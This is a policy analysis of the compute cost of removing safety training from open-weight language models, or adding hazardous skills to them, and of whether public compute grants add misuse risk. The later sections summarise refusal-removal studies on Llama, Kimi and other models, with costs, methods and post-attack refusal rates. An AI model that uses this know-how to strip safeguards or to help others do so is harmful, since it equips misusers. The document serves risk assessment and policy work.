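# The compute cost of removing safeguards from open-weight AI models or adding hazardous skills to them

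## Open weights, fine-tuning and how compute is priced

An AI model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that the model uses to turn an input into an output. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights are public, so anyone with enough hardware can run and change it. Most developers of open-weight models also give them safety training, which comes after pretraining and teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Anyone who downloads the weights can undo this by training the model further. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US telecommunications agency, puts the cost at under $200 for one model with 13 billion parameters.

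A public compute allocation is computing time that a government programme grants free or below market price. It usually goes to people outside the big technology companies. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes how governments have begun to subsidise access to compute for this group.

If removing a safeguard costs no more than a dinner or a laptop, a grant of free public compute saves a malicious user almost nothing, so it probably does little to change who can misuse a model. Other harmful changes may cost far more, and a grant could let more people make them. The useful measure is marginal risk, the risk that something adds to what people could already do without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, applies this measure to the release of models. It also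 fits subsidies fairly well, but applying it requires knowing what each kind of change costs.

### What publishing the weights changes

A developer that hosts its own model can add safeguards outside the weights. It can filter requests and answers, monitor how customers use the model, limit how often they query it and close the accounts of people who abuse it. These safeguards depend on every request passing through the developer's machines, so they don't restrict someone who runs their own copy and needs no account. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user who holds the weights can trivially disable an external filter, and that nobody is left in a central position to monitor use or enforce a policy.

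The developer also cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases from 2025. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but motivated people can still find a copy that someone has stored or re-hosted.

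Researchers have also removed refusals from closed models, using the application programming interfaces (APIs) through which some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites one such case but notes that doing the same thing with public weights is far cheaper. The hosting company can still respond, for instance by inspecting the data that a customer submits for training or mixing in examples that reinforce safe behaviour. NTIA notes that these measures do not work reliably on a model whose weights are widely available.

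The only safeguards that stay with a downloaded model are those trained into its weights. Casper and colleagues say that a user can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so defenders can at most make the work onerous. Tamper resistance is how much further training or editing a safeguard withstands before it fails, which makes it a measure of the cost of removing that safeguard.

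Not everyone has to pay that cost. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sort potential users into four tiers:

- ordinary users, who don't modify weights at all;
- skilled developers working on a single machine with public tools;
- professional teams able to retrain a whole model;
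- well-resourced actors with money, data and compute comparable to a developer's own.

Their main point is that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which an ordinary user can then download without paying for any training. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models with disabled safeguards are already in circulation, so for many models the relevant cost may be the download and a machine to run the model on.

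### How models learn, and three ways to change them

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of building a language model. The model processes trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and learns to predict what comes next. Casper and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove later. Safety training follows, uses much less data and often relies on human ratings of the model's answers. It mainly changes how the model responds and leaves most of what the model learned in place.

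Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data or tasks. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices added beside each large one. This mainly saves memory. *LoRAFusion* (2025) describes a standard set-up in which full fine-tuning needs 16 bytes per weight to store the weight, its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and some running statistics. With LoRA, each original weight needs only 2 bytes and the added matrices are small, so the total falls nearly eightfold.

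*LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, found that LoRA can match full fine-tuning on the amounts of data typical of training after pretraining. Very large datasets can exceed what LoRA's added parameters can store, but this limit probably doesn't matter for small jobs.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards success, which makes the successful behaviour more likely. RL doesn't require written-out correct answers, but it does require tasks that can be scored reliably, and the model has to generate a great many attempts.

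Three sorts of harmful change draw on these methods, and their costs have little to do with one another.

Refusal removal means changing a model's weights so that it no longer declines harmful requests. The model already gained the relevant knowledge in pretraining, so the extra training only has to change how it responds, and a small amount can be enough.

Restoring or adding knowledge is, in principle, a larger job. A model may lack hazardous knowledge because its developer used data filtering, which means leaving hazardous material out of the pretraining data, or because the material was missing for some other reason. Someone then has to find that material and train the model on it, and the compute needed grows with the amount of material. The same issue arises for biological foundation models, which learn from protein or genome sequences instead of ordinary text.

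Training skills means making the model better at doing something, such as carrying a cyber operation through many dependent steps. Training on text about the task may not be enough, and the obvious alternative is to have the model practice it through reinforcement learning (RL). OpenAI uses the term "malicious fine-tuning" for fine-tuning a model to be as capable as possible in a hazardous domain in order to estimate the worst case. This can combine all three changes, so its cost is a poor guide to the cost of removing refusals alone.

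### From tokens to dollars

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. An exaFLOP is 10^18 of them. For a language model the usual estimate is:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a technical guide, derives the 6 FLOP per parameter per token from matrix multiplication. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then runs backward through the model to work out how to adjust it. This takes two more calculations of the same size, one to compute the gradient for the weights and one to pass the error signal back to earlier layers, which adds 4 FLOP and brings the total to 6.

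LoRA cuts the count from 6 to about 4 FLOP per parameter per token, because frozen weights need no gradients of their own. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a companion guide to the Thinking Machines experiments, likewise puts LoRA at about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning. In practice the saving may be smaller. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) found that, on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, two versions of LoRA used 95% and 85% of the compute of full fine-tuning to reach the same level, since they needed more training steps. Those were single runs on a very small model, but they are a reason to keep 6 FLOP as the default.

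Reinforcement learning (RL) also requires compute to generate text, about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, whether or not an attempt succeeds.

Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of training emissions, uses the number of active parameters in the formula instead of the total. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion per token. Its training compute per token is therefore about that of a 13-billion-parameter model.

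Turning compute into time requires the speed of the chip. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor used for one hour, and since processors differ greatly in speed the figure means little without the model's name. Manufacturers publish a peak speed for each number format, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The share of the peak that a job achieves is its utilisation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives 30–50% as typical of large distributed training runs. A small or badly configured job could well do worse. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues use the same relation in reverse, to estimate compute from reported training times. Here it gives:

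**GPU-hours = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)**

Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a harmless dataset of 10 million tokens (perhaps seven or eight million English words), for example, takes 6 × 70 billion × 10 million operations, or 4.2 exaFLOP. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre processor, peaks at about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format usually used for training. At 34% utilisation, the job takes about 3.5 H100-hours, which costs $14 at $4 an hour.

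The $4 is a reasonable middle value, though H100s have no single market price. Akash Network, a marketplace for rented computing, checked list prices on 12 September 2026 and found on-demand H100s at about $2 to $12 an hour, with one tracker's median near $3.39. IntuitionLabs cites a comparison with medians of $4.17 at specialist GPU clouds and $7.89 at the largest providers. With the lowest and highest of these prices and Epoch's range for utilisation, the example would cost between roughly $5 and just under $50. Providers also rent GPUs in bundles. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists an eight-GPU machine from Amazon at $47.76 an hour, and the example would need it for less than half an hour.

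A threefold uncertainty in either direction hardly matters when the estimate is $14, but at $100,000 it may determine whether a small group can pay.

The formula also shows why changing a model is so much cheaper than building one. Pretraining the same 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens would take a million times as much compute, about 3.5 million H100-hours, or $14 million at the same rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who downloads the weights pays only for the fine-tuning.

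### What the headline figures leave out

A figure such as $14 is the price of one successful run for somebody who already has everything else they need. Real projects rarely succeed on the first run. If a project takes twenty runs, they cost $280, and testing each version adds more. Published costs often cover only the final run, so two studies can report very different costs for similar work because only one includes failed runs.

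Data can cost more than compute. The formula counts tokens regardless of their source. General text is nearly free, but specialised material may be scarce or need expert preparation, and RL requires working tasks and a way to score the results. NTIA makes this point about cyberattacks, saying that fine-tuning is most likely to help groups that operate often enough to have rich training data and environments to experiment in.

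Sastry and colleagues count skilled people as an input to AI development, alongside data, algorithms and compute. A specialist's pay for one day would be many times the $14, and someone without the skill can't easily hire a specialist for an illegal purpose. NTIA adds that the need for expertise and laboratory equipment is a barrier to making a pathogen or chemical agent, whatever a model can explain.

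Of the factors this pricing omits, memory grows most with the size of the model. At 2 bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters occupies 140 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80, so loading the model takes two. Full fine-tuning at 16 bytes per parameter would need 1,120 gigabytes, or fourteen H100s, not counting working space. A mixture-of-experts model needs as much memory as any other model with the same total number of parameters, because the machine must hold all of them even though each token uses only a few. At 16-bit precision, a model with a trillion total parameters would fill 25 H100s and cost $100 an hour to keep loaded at the $4 rate, however little training the user does. Storing the numbers at lower precision reduces the memory needed. Even so, Tse and colleagues conclude that the compute and expertise needed to serve and fine-tune the largest open-weight models concentrate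 this risk among well-resourced actors.

A public allocation of free GPU-hours would cover some of these missing costs, namely failed runs and the hardware that holds a large model, each of which can cost many times the headline price. It would not supply hazardous data, a skilled engineer or a laboratory.

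## Three views on whether subsidised compute matters

Free GPU-hours help a would-be misuser only if computing time is what that person lacks. There are three main views on when that is so:

- The cheapness argument is that harmful changes to open-weight models cost so little that anyone who wants one can already pay, so a subsidy adds nothing.
- The large-training argument is that the most dangerous changes need a lot of training, and a public allocation could supply it to someone who couldn't buy it.
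- The bottleneck argument is that data, expertise and physical work usually run out before compute does, and that public compute also pays for defensive research.

Few people have directly argued whether subsidised compute matters. Writers on open weights mostly discuss whether developers should release models. Writers on compute governance, which means using control over computing power as a policy tool, mostly discuss training runs that cost many millions of dollars. Planners of public programmes wrote mainly about fair access and privacy. None of these groups has set out any of the three arguments in full, and their conclusion about subsidies usually has to be inferred from what they wrote.

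### Too cheap for a subsidy to matter

The cheapness argument has three premises:

1. The harmful changes that matter cost little.
2. Anyone who seriously wants to make one can pay for it or already owns the hardware.
3. A subsidy affects misuse only by letting people do what they could not otherwise afford.

If all three hold, subsidised compute adds no marginal risk.

The first premise is well supported for refusal removal. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. They present this as a limit on compute governance, since regulators cannot reliably control such modest hardware, and they call for other policies to address it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) likewise write in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from a Brussels think tank, that people can fine-tune away a model's safeguards "with minimal cost and effort".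 They conclude that developers should publish weights only when there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable. Neither group concludes that subsidies are harmless, and Sastry and colleagues want oversight of them.

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) gives the most detailed numbers on misuse that needs little compute, though they concern running models, not changing them. Puri, a researcher at RAND, began with test scores for more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard. The model size needed to average 35% across six tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri then took historical cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes, and broke each one into the posts, images and audio clips a model would have to produce. Using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, Puri measured the compute for each item on a single Nvidia V100, an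 older data-centre processor. Puri then ran simulations that varied assumptions such as length and image size to estimate a range for each campaign.

Ten V100s would exceed the upper estimate for every campaign, and Puri says someone could buy them second-hand for a few thousand dollars. One of the campaigns was the automated posting around the Brexit referendum, which involved roughly 50,000 to 100,000 posts.

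Puri also measured ordinary work, such as predicting protein structures and training a recommendation engine. Each of these jobs took more compute than any of the campaigns. The compute used for one biomedical experiment could produce hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop much normal research.

Puri's paper criticises regulation that relies on compute thresholds and makes no mention of public grants. Applying its argument to grants is an inference, and doing so raises a problem for both sides. A misuser hardly needs a grant to run such a campaign, but almost any useful research grant would provide enough compute for one, so a public programme couldn't prevent this kind of misuse by keeping its grants small.

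The simulations are limited evidence for the cheapness argument. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proven that models this small can run the campaigns successfully, though some studies suggest they can. One found that open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. The bigger limitation is that the campaigns use unmodified models, so they show that some harm needs no fine-tuning but not how much harder changes would cost.

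The cheapness argument is weakest here because most of its evidence concerns refusal removal and digital fraud, while its conclusion covers every harmful change. That conclusion follows only if expensive changes, such as long training runs, add little hazard beyond what cheap ones, such as removing refusals, already provide. If weeks of reinforcement learning (RL) could turn a model that explains a cyberattack into one that carries it out, the $200 figure is irrelevant to that risk.

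The argument that compute is already cheap gets stronger as prices fall. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024), a Cambridge master's dissertation, contrasts a "Big Compute" world, in which dangerous models need large, visible data centres, with a world of small, open and easily modified models. It cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that the cost of training a model to any fixed level of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years. If fine-tuning costs followed the same trend, which is uncertain, a change that costs $1 million today would cost about $1,000 in five years.

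The newest capabilities would still be expensive. Sastry and colleagues write that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls, while the compute needed to reach the frontier rises. A subsidy might therefore mainly let a poorly funded person make a costly change sooner. That could still matter if defenders needed that time to prepare.

### Harmful changes that a grant could pay for

The large-training argument depends on four conditions:

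1. Some harmful changes need far more training than refusal removal does.
2. This training works, and makes a model substantially more dangerous than the cheap changes do.
3. A misuser could obtain a public allocation large enough to pay for it.
4. The misuser has no easier source of compute.

All four must hold for the argument to work. If each had even odds and they were independent, the chance of all four holding would be one in sixteen. The real odds are unknown and the four are surely not independent, but the argument weakens quickly as doubts accumulate. It may still justify cheap precautions, because a small chance of a very large harm can be worth guarding against.

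Sastry and colleagues come closest to this view. They praise efforts to give non-profit and academic groups more compute, and expect the overwhelming majority of recipients to use it for public benefit. In a footnote, they add that without proper oversight these efforts could carry the same risks as AI development in general. They cite science funding in other fields, where weak oversight has let public money pay for unjustifiably risky research, and conclude that subsidised compute "must therefore still be subject to oversight". They seem to be thinking more of a legitimate but reckless scientist than of a criminal who lies on an application.

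The most developed proposal for such oversight dates from June 2022. The US government was planning the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme to give academic researchers computing time and data, and its task force had asked for comments on an interim report. Heim and Anderljung (2022) responded for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford. Their *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* recommended that projects receiving more compute face more review.

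They reasoned that models tend to perform better when developers train them with more compute, and that more capable models have more uses, good and bad. Compute is therefore a rough early indicator of a model's potential impact. They thought a project's stated purpose was a poor substitute, because people can use a system in ways its developers never intended. They gave the example of a drug-discovery tool that someone could repurpose to design toxic substances.

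Under their scheme, a researcher with a small grant might only have to describe the planned work, sign a code of conduct and accept occasional spot checks by the programme. Researchers on large projects would go through an extended review and agree to policies on publication. Their projects might also need outside audits or red-teaming, in which testers look for ways to make a system fail or cause harm. Heim and Anderljung suggested setting the boundaries between project sizes as fractions of the compute used to train leading models. The boundaries would differ by field because, for instance, leading protein-folding models need much less compute than leading language models.

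Their comment also covers harm without a malicious applicant. An honest researcher could train a model with public compute and publish its weights, and "criminals, propagators of misinformation, or autocratic governments" could then misuse it. The third and fourth conditions no longer matter in that case, because the misuser never applies for public compute and needs only enough compute to run the model, or perhaps to fine-tune it a little.

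Heim and Anderljung proposed that the NAIRR host such models itself and let researchers use them through an API, with monitoring and a separate application for models that are easy to misuse. The NAIRR Task Force's *NAIRR TF Final Report 2023* (2023) adopted the principle that larger requests should face a higher bar. But it also recommended open source as the default for products developed with federal funds, and the exceptions it listed were for small businesses and protected data. A grantee who trained a hazardous model would therefore publish it by default. FedScoop quotes Manish Parashar, who co-chaired the task force, as saying that they wanted to keep monitoring research after enabling it, though he was addressing concerns about privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

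Reviewing projects by size works less well for fine-tuning than for training from scratch. Heim and Anderljung expected developers to keep more and more of their large models behind APIs. Many have done so, but open-weight models have spread widely too. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. A grantee can start from one of these, so the size of the grant indicates very little about the final model's capabilities.

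The harmless $14 fine-tuning job priced earlier took 4.2 exaFLOP. Sastry and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2 × 10^25 operations. If a programme began its stricter reviews at a thousandth of that, the threshold would be 20,000 exaFLOP, nearly 5,000 times as much as the fine-tuning job used. At 34% utilisation and $4 an hour, as assumed earlier, a project could use about 16,500 H100-hours, or $66,000 of compute, before reaching that threshold.

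For a $14 job this gap is probably harmless, since anyone could pay for it privately. It would be a problem for a dangerous change costing perhaps $10,000 to $60,000, which is too much for many individuals but small by the standards of AI development. A programme can close much of the gap by lowering the request size at which closer review begins. The NAIRR planners, for example, would have reserved their lightest review for requests of around $1,000.

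A separate question is whether any dangerous changes are also expensive. Sastry and colleagues suggest that with biological foundation models, the risk may come from much smaller training runs. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set its reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. On the same assumptions, that is about 83,000 H100-hours, or $330,000, which few individuals could pay but a large research allocation might cover. However, the threshold is a regulatory line for training a model, not a measurement of what a hazardous change costs. For language models, OpenAI assumed an adversary with a seven-figure compute budget when it estimated the worst case for its open-weight release.

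The fourth condition may be the hardest to meet, because cloud companies already rent GPUs to paying customers. A report from the think tank CNAS (2023) recommended "Know Your Customer" checks, like those banks make, on users of large amounts of compute. The version in the 2023 executive order targeted foreign customers buying enough compute for a run of 10^26 operations. Sastry and colleagues estimated that such a run would cost at least $100 million, so a buyer spending $330,000 would have been far below the threshold.

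Kembery also worries about decentralised marketplaces, where owners of spare GPUs rent them to strangers, because malicious users could fine-tune models there without attracting attention. These networks were small in mid-2024. Kembery gave the size of one, Akash, as 85 Nvidia A100 GPUs, compared with 5,400 at a mid-sized AI company, but removing a model's refusals takes far fewer than 85.

Applicants for a compute grant pay nothing, but they have to give a name, an affiliation and a description of the project, whereas people who rent compute usually say little about what it is for. A public allocation would therefore suit an unusual kind of misuser, who has the credentials to qualify and the skill to use the compute but not much money, and who is willing to leave a record. A rogue member of a university laboratory might fit, but a criminal group with income probably wouldn't bother to apply.

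### Other inputs that run out first

The bottleneck argument is that most would-be misusers lack data, expertise or physical means rather than compute, and that public compute also supports work that makes misuse harder. If the first claim is true, subsidies add little risk, and if the second is also true, a well-run programme could reduce risk overall.

NTIA's point about expertise and laboratory equipment supports the first claim for biological and chemical weapons. The agency adds that the threat depends on how easily people can get the materials and on the legal prohibitions they face. On cyberattacks, it notes that hackers may not want to spend time and money adding AI models to their methods when their existing tools already work. Sastry and colleagues, writing about compute programmes, similarly say that extra compute is useful only to people with the skill to use it. Puri suggests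 that officials identify and safeguard the materials and datasets an attack would need. NTIA and Puri discuss AI misuse in general, so applying their points to subsidies is an inference.

The claim is much stronger for some harms than for others. Unlike making a pathogen, running a phishing campaign doesn't require a laboratory, and Puri's simulated campaigns need little beyond a model and some hardware. Cyber operations probably fall in between.

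Compute can also partly substitute for other inputs. Kembery notes that developers can fine-tune small models on the output of larger ones, which uses compute to produce training data. If this worked well in a hazardous field, a shortage of data would be less of an obstacle and free compute would be more useful to a misuser, though it would not replace a laboratory.

People who otherwise disagree about regulation support the second claim. Hyperdimensional's *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure*, an essay from early 2024, is by a critic of SB 1047, a California bill to regulate AI developers. The essay supports the bill's plan for a public computing cluster but says the federal government should build one instead. It argues that aligning models with human values and understanding how they work are unsolved scientific problems, and that universities have the people to study them but not the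 machines. Stanford had several hundred H100s at the time, while Meta expected to have 350,000 by the end of the year.

In *Recommendations for the National AI Research Resource Task Force*, a comment from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Cary asked the programme to support research on safety and security. Cary thought it should provide data, compute and talent together. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also lists AI safety research among the purposes that public AI compute serves well.

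Open-model advocates make a related case. Three Stanford groups, including the university's AI institute, HAI, told the US government that broad restrictions on open models would make it harder to develop strong security measures. They favoured targeted safeguards and continued public investment in research. NTIA gives an example of how open weights help defenders. A company can fine-tune a model on its sensitive data to detect cyber threats without sending that data to an outside provider. Neither source compares these benefits with the chance that someone would misuse a compute grant.

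Sastry and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to become available on hardware that governments can't realistically control. In response, governments could use the large computing resources they do control for defences, such as tools for cybersecurity and biosecurity. They could also subsidise the running of those tools, or require developers who build them with public compute to release them openly.

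How much subsidised compute would help depends on whether defence is feasible. Puri warns that using AI to design a biological weapon may be much easier than using it to produce a vaccine and get it to a whole population. Even where good defensive tools exist, many organisations lack the money and staff to adopt them. If a programme gives out compute for general research, little of it may go to defence.

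The two claims are also in tension. According to the Hyperdimensional essay, compute is what skilled academics lack. If so, compute would also be the missing input for a skilled academic who intended harm. One possible reply is that defensive research needs far more compute than misuse, because it involves studying many models in depth while a misuser may need to change only one. That is plausible for refusal removal but much less clear for training new skills. The bottleneck argument therefore implies that a grant would make a difference for fewer people, but still for some.

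### The disputed points

The disagreement comes down to four costs and a comparison:

- How much does it cost to remove refusals? There is little dispute that it is cheap for small and medium-sized models. The answer is less certain for the largest open-weight models.
- Can developers make refusal removal expensive? Better safeguards would have an odd side effect here. If removing them cost $100,000 instead of $200, the cheapness argument would no longer apply to those models, and a subsidy could begin to matter.
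- How much does it cost to give a model hazardous knowledge that it lacks? If the bottleneck argument is right, compute will be a small part of the bill.
- How much does it cost to train a hazardous skill, and does the training work? The large-training argument depends heavily on this, because long runs of RL are an obvious way to spend a large allocation.
- What would an allocation add to the compute that a misuser could already buy, rent or borrow? The answer depends on the size of the grants, on who can get them and what checks they face, and on whether grantees publish the weights of what they train.

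## What it costs to remove refusals

Most published cost figures for harmful changes to open-weight models are for removing refusals. The studies that report them usually give the model's refusal rate, the share of harmful requests it declines, before and after the change. They also test the general ability of both versions, because a model that answers everything badly would be of little use. The usual test is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from elementary to professional level.

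### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta invested heavily in safety training before it released the Llama 2-Chat models in 2023. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) undid that training with one GPU and less than $200. This sum covered renting the GPU and generating the training data, but not labor.

The original 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions, or 95%. The modified version refused five, or 0.6%, and a person read all of its answers to catch refusals that an automatic search had missed. Its test scores showed no sign of lost ability, rising from 62% to 63% on MMLU and from 82% to 83% on a test of everyday reasoning.

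Lermen and colleagues also tried a simple trick in the wording of the requests, without changing the weights. The models still refused 35–55% of the time. Changing the weights therefore added a good deal to what a user could already do by rewording requests.

According to the acknowledgements, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, supported the work with its compute cluster. So subsidised compute has probably already helped pay for removing refusals, though in this case the researchers kept the modified weights private and wanted to warn developers.

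Less than a year later, *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) removed refusals from Llama 3. On one Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, standard fine-tuning took five minutes and cost under $0.50 for the model with 8 billion parameters, and took 45 minutes and cost under $2.50 for the one with 70 billion. Newer techniques cut the times to one minute for the smaller model and 30 minutes for the larger. Volkov also removed the smaller model's refusals in half an hour on a free online service, so a misuser can already get enough free compute for a model of that size without applying to a public programme.

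Volkov tested the models on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests sorted by subject, and counted how often each model tried to comply. Before the change, the 70-billion-parameter model tried to comply with 7% of requests about chemical and biological harm. Afterward, it tried to comply with 96–100%, depending on the technique. For cybercrime, the rate rose from 39% to 81–100%. These figures measure only willingness, and Volkov notes that a model could score highly while producing gibberish. On general exams, however, most of the larger model's scores moved by about two points or less. The exception was school mathematics, where it scored 92% before the change and 84–92% after.

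Volkov also claims that removing refusals took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The 2022 figure is extrapolated from Alpaca, a project that spent 24 GPU-hours fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model. Scaling that up to 65 billion parameters gives about 220 GPU-hours. But Alpaca dates from 2023, and it taught a model to follow instructions and had no refusals to remove. The comparison also sets a 65-billion-parameter model against an 8-billion-parameter one with similar general ability, so roughly eightfold of the fall comes from the model being smaller. The 2023 figure rests on private communication about a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The compute needed clearly fell, but nobody measured a fall from hundreds of GPU-hours to minutes on the same task.

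Most users would have paid even less than $2.50. According to Volkov, a good version of the larger Llama 3 model with refusals removed was publicly available 20 days after the original came out. The fine-tuning also produces a file of less than 100 megabytes that other people can add to their own copies of the model.

### Small models, and the price of starting from scratch

In *Token Buncher*, Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026) propose a defence against harmful fine-tuning, which they tested by doing such fine-tuning themselves. They trained three models from Alibaba and Mistral, with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters, on two Nvidia H200s, a successor to the H100 with more memory. Each run took between 1.00 and 1.83 GPU-hours, which would cost $4 to a little over $7 at the $4 an hour assumed earlier for an H100, though an H200 may rent for more. Five earlier papers they list for comparison used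 between 0.38 and 1.08 GPU-hours, on various processors.

Feng and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model took about 22 times as many GPU-hours as Volkov's, even though the chips were newer, partly because they used full fine-tuning in these runs while Volkov used a form of LoRA. Published prices depend heavily on how hard the researchers tried to save money, and few people have a reason to try when prices are this low.

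The quality of the result varied much more than the cost. Feng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model in four ways, each taking 1.5 to 1.7 GPU-hours. An automatic judge rated 6% of the original model's answers to one set of dangerous requests as harmful, compared with 30% to 79% for the trained versions. The original model scored 89% on school mathematics; one trained version matched that score, and another fell to 33%. Someone with little skill could easily spend the same few dollars and get a much worse model, and more compute would not obviously help.

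There is another way to get a model that doesn't refuse. A base model is what pretraining produces, before the developer teaches it to follow instructions or to decline harmful ones. Anyone who can download a base model can do the instruction training themselves and leave out the refusals. Feng and colleagues collected the costs of three ordinary projects that trained models to follow instructions:

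- Tulu 3, with 8 billion parameters, took 500 H100-hours.
- InfinityInstruct, with 7 billion, took 1,024 H100-hours.
- Orca, with 13 billion, took 2,560 A100-hours.

They conclude that this route costs about 270 to 1,400 times as much as fine-tuning a finished model. The ratio is rough because it compares runs on different processors and models of different sizes. At $4 an hour, the three projects would cost about $2,000, $4,100 and $10,200. The last figure is probably too high because that project used A100s, which are older and usually cheaper.

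If a developer also publishes the base model, a misuser can start from it and avoid any safeguard in the finished version for a few thousand dollars, at least for models of this size. At that price, a small public grant could make a difference to some people. But nobody needs to spend that much while removing the finished version's refusals costs $7.

### Models with a trillion parameters

The largest open-weight models are a better test of whether removing refusals takes little compute, because they are the most capable and the hardest to run. Two tests in 2026 used Kimi models from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer.

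In an independent evaluation in April, Kimi K2.5's refusals reportedly fell from 100% to 5% for under $500 and about ten hours of work. These figures deserve less weight than the measurements above because they are second-hand. Alone, they also don't show how skilled the tester was or how much ability the model lost. The price is plausible, since a machine with eight H200s was enough for work on an earlier Kimi model of about the same size, and eight GPUs at $4 an hour each would cost $320 for ten hours. If the ten hours were a specialist's time, however, labour may well have been the larger cost, because at $100 an hour it would come to $1,000, more than twice the reported bill.

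The earlier model was Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) describe an attempt to remove its cybersecurity refusals and keep the others. They work for Cracken AI, a company that wanted a model for authorised attacks on clients' systems and found that safety training interfered. They then applied the same procedure to 23 other open-weight models, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters.

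The study took about 600 GPU-hours on H200s, or $2,400 at $4 an hour. That averages 25 GPU-hours, or $100, per model, including six versions of each at different strengths. The paper gives no separate figure for Kimi K2, which must have cost more than the average. It could hardly have cost more than the $2,400 total, unless that total excludes early trials on it.

On the company's own test, Kimi K2's refusals of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7%. On requests taken from established benchmarks, they fell only from 88% to 51%. Hadetskyi and colleagues found that the changed model complied less readily the more a request differed from the ones they had used to change it. The company's test therefore overstates the drop in refusals, and a user with different requests would probably have seen a refusal rate closer to 51%.

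But their goal was harder than a misuser's because they wanted to keep the refusals on other subjects. Kimi K2 still declined 88% of the benchmark requests about chemical and biological harm. Their first attempts failed by this standard because they removed refusals across all subjects, which a misuser would consider a success. They also mention public versions of Kimi K2 that refuse only 0–20% of requests on any subject.

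The models lost little general ability. DeepSeek-V3's MMLU score fell by 2.8 percentage points, and none of the other 23 models' scores changed by more than 0.6 points.

The procedure had little effect on some models. Refusals by Mistral Large, which has 123 billion parameters, did not fall at all. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, refusals fell by 39 percentage points in the version with 8 billion parameters but by only about one point in the version with 14 billion. Size was a poor predictor of resistance, and the type of safety training was a better one. Hadetskyi and colleagues concede that existing public tools can remove refusals from even the resistant models, though these tools remove them on all subjects.

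The percentages above are also only loosely comparable, because the studies counted refusals in different ways. Some used automatic judges, while others, including the one by Hadetskyi and colleagues, used phrase matching, which looks for stock refusal phrases and can miss a politely evasive answer. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites a comparison of phrase matching and an automatic judge called WildGuard with human judgement. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, phrase matching scored 0.37 and WildGuard scored 0.61.

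### Why so little training is enough

Safety training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place and mainly makes a refusal more likely than an answer, so a little further training can make the model answer again. Studies of models' internals support this. Young summarises a study in which a common form of safety training taught the model to bypass its capacity for toxic text without removing that capacity. Another study found that safety training makes only minimal changes to the weights, which divert unsafe requests from the usual path. A third put the weights that matter most for safety at about 3% of the total. Hadetskyi and colleagues cite researchers who argue that safety training is shallow because it mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer.

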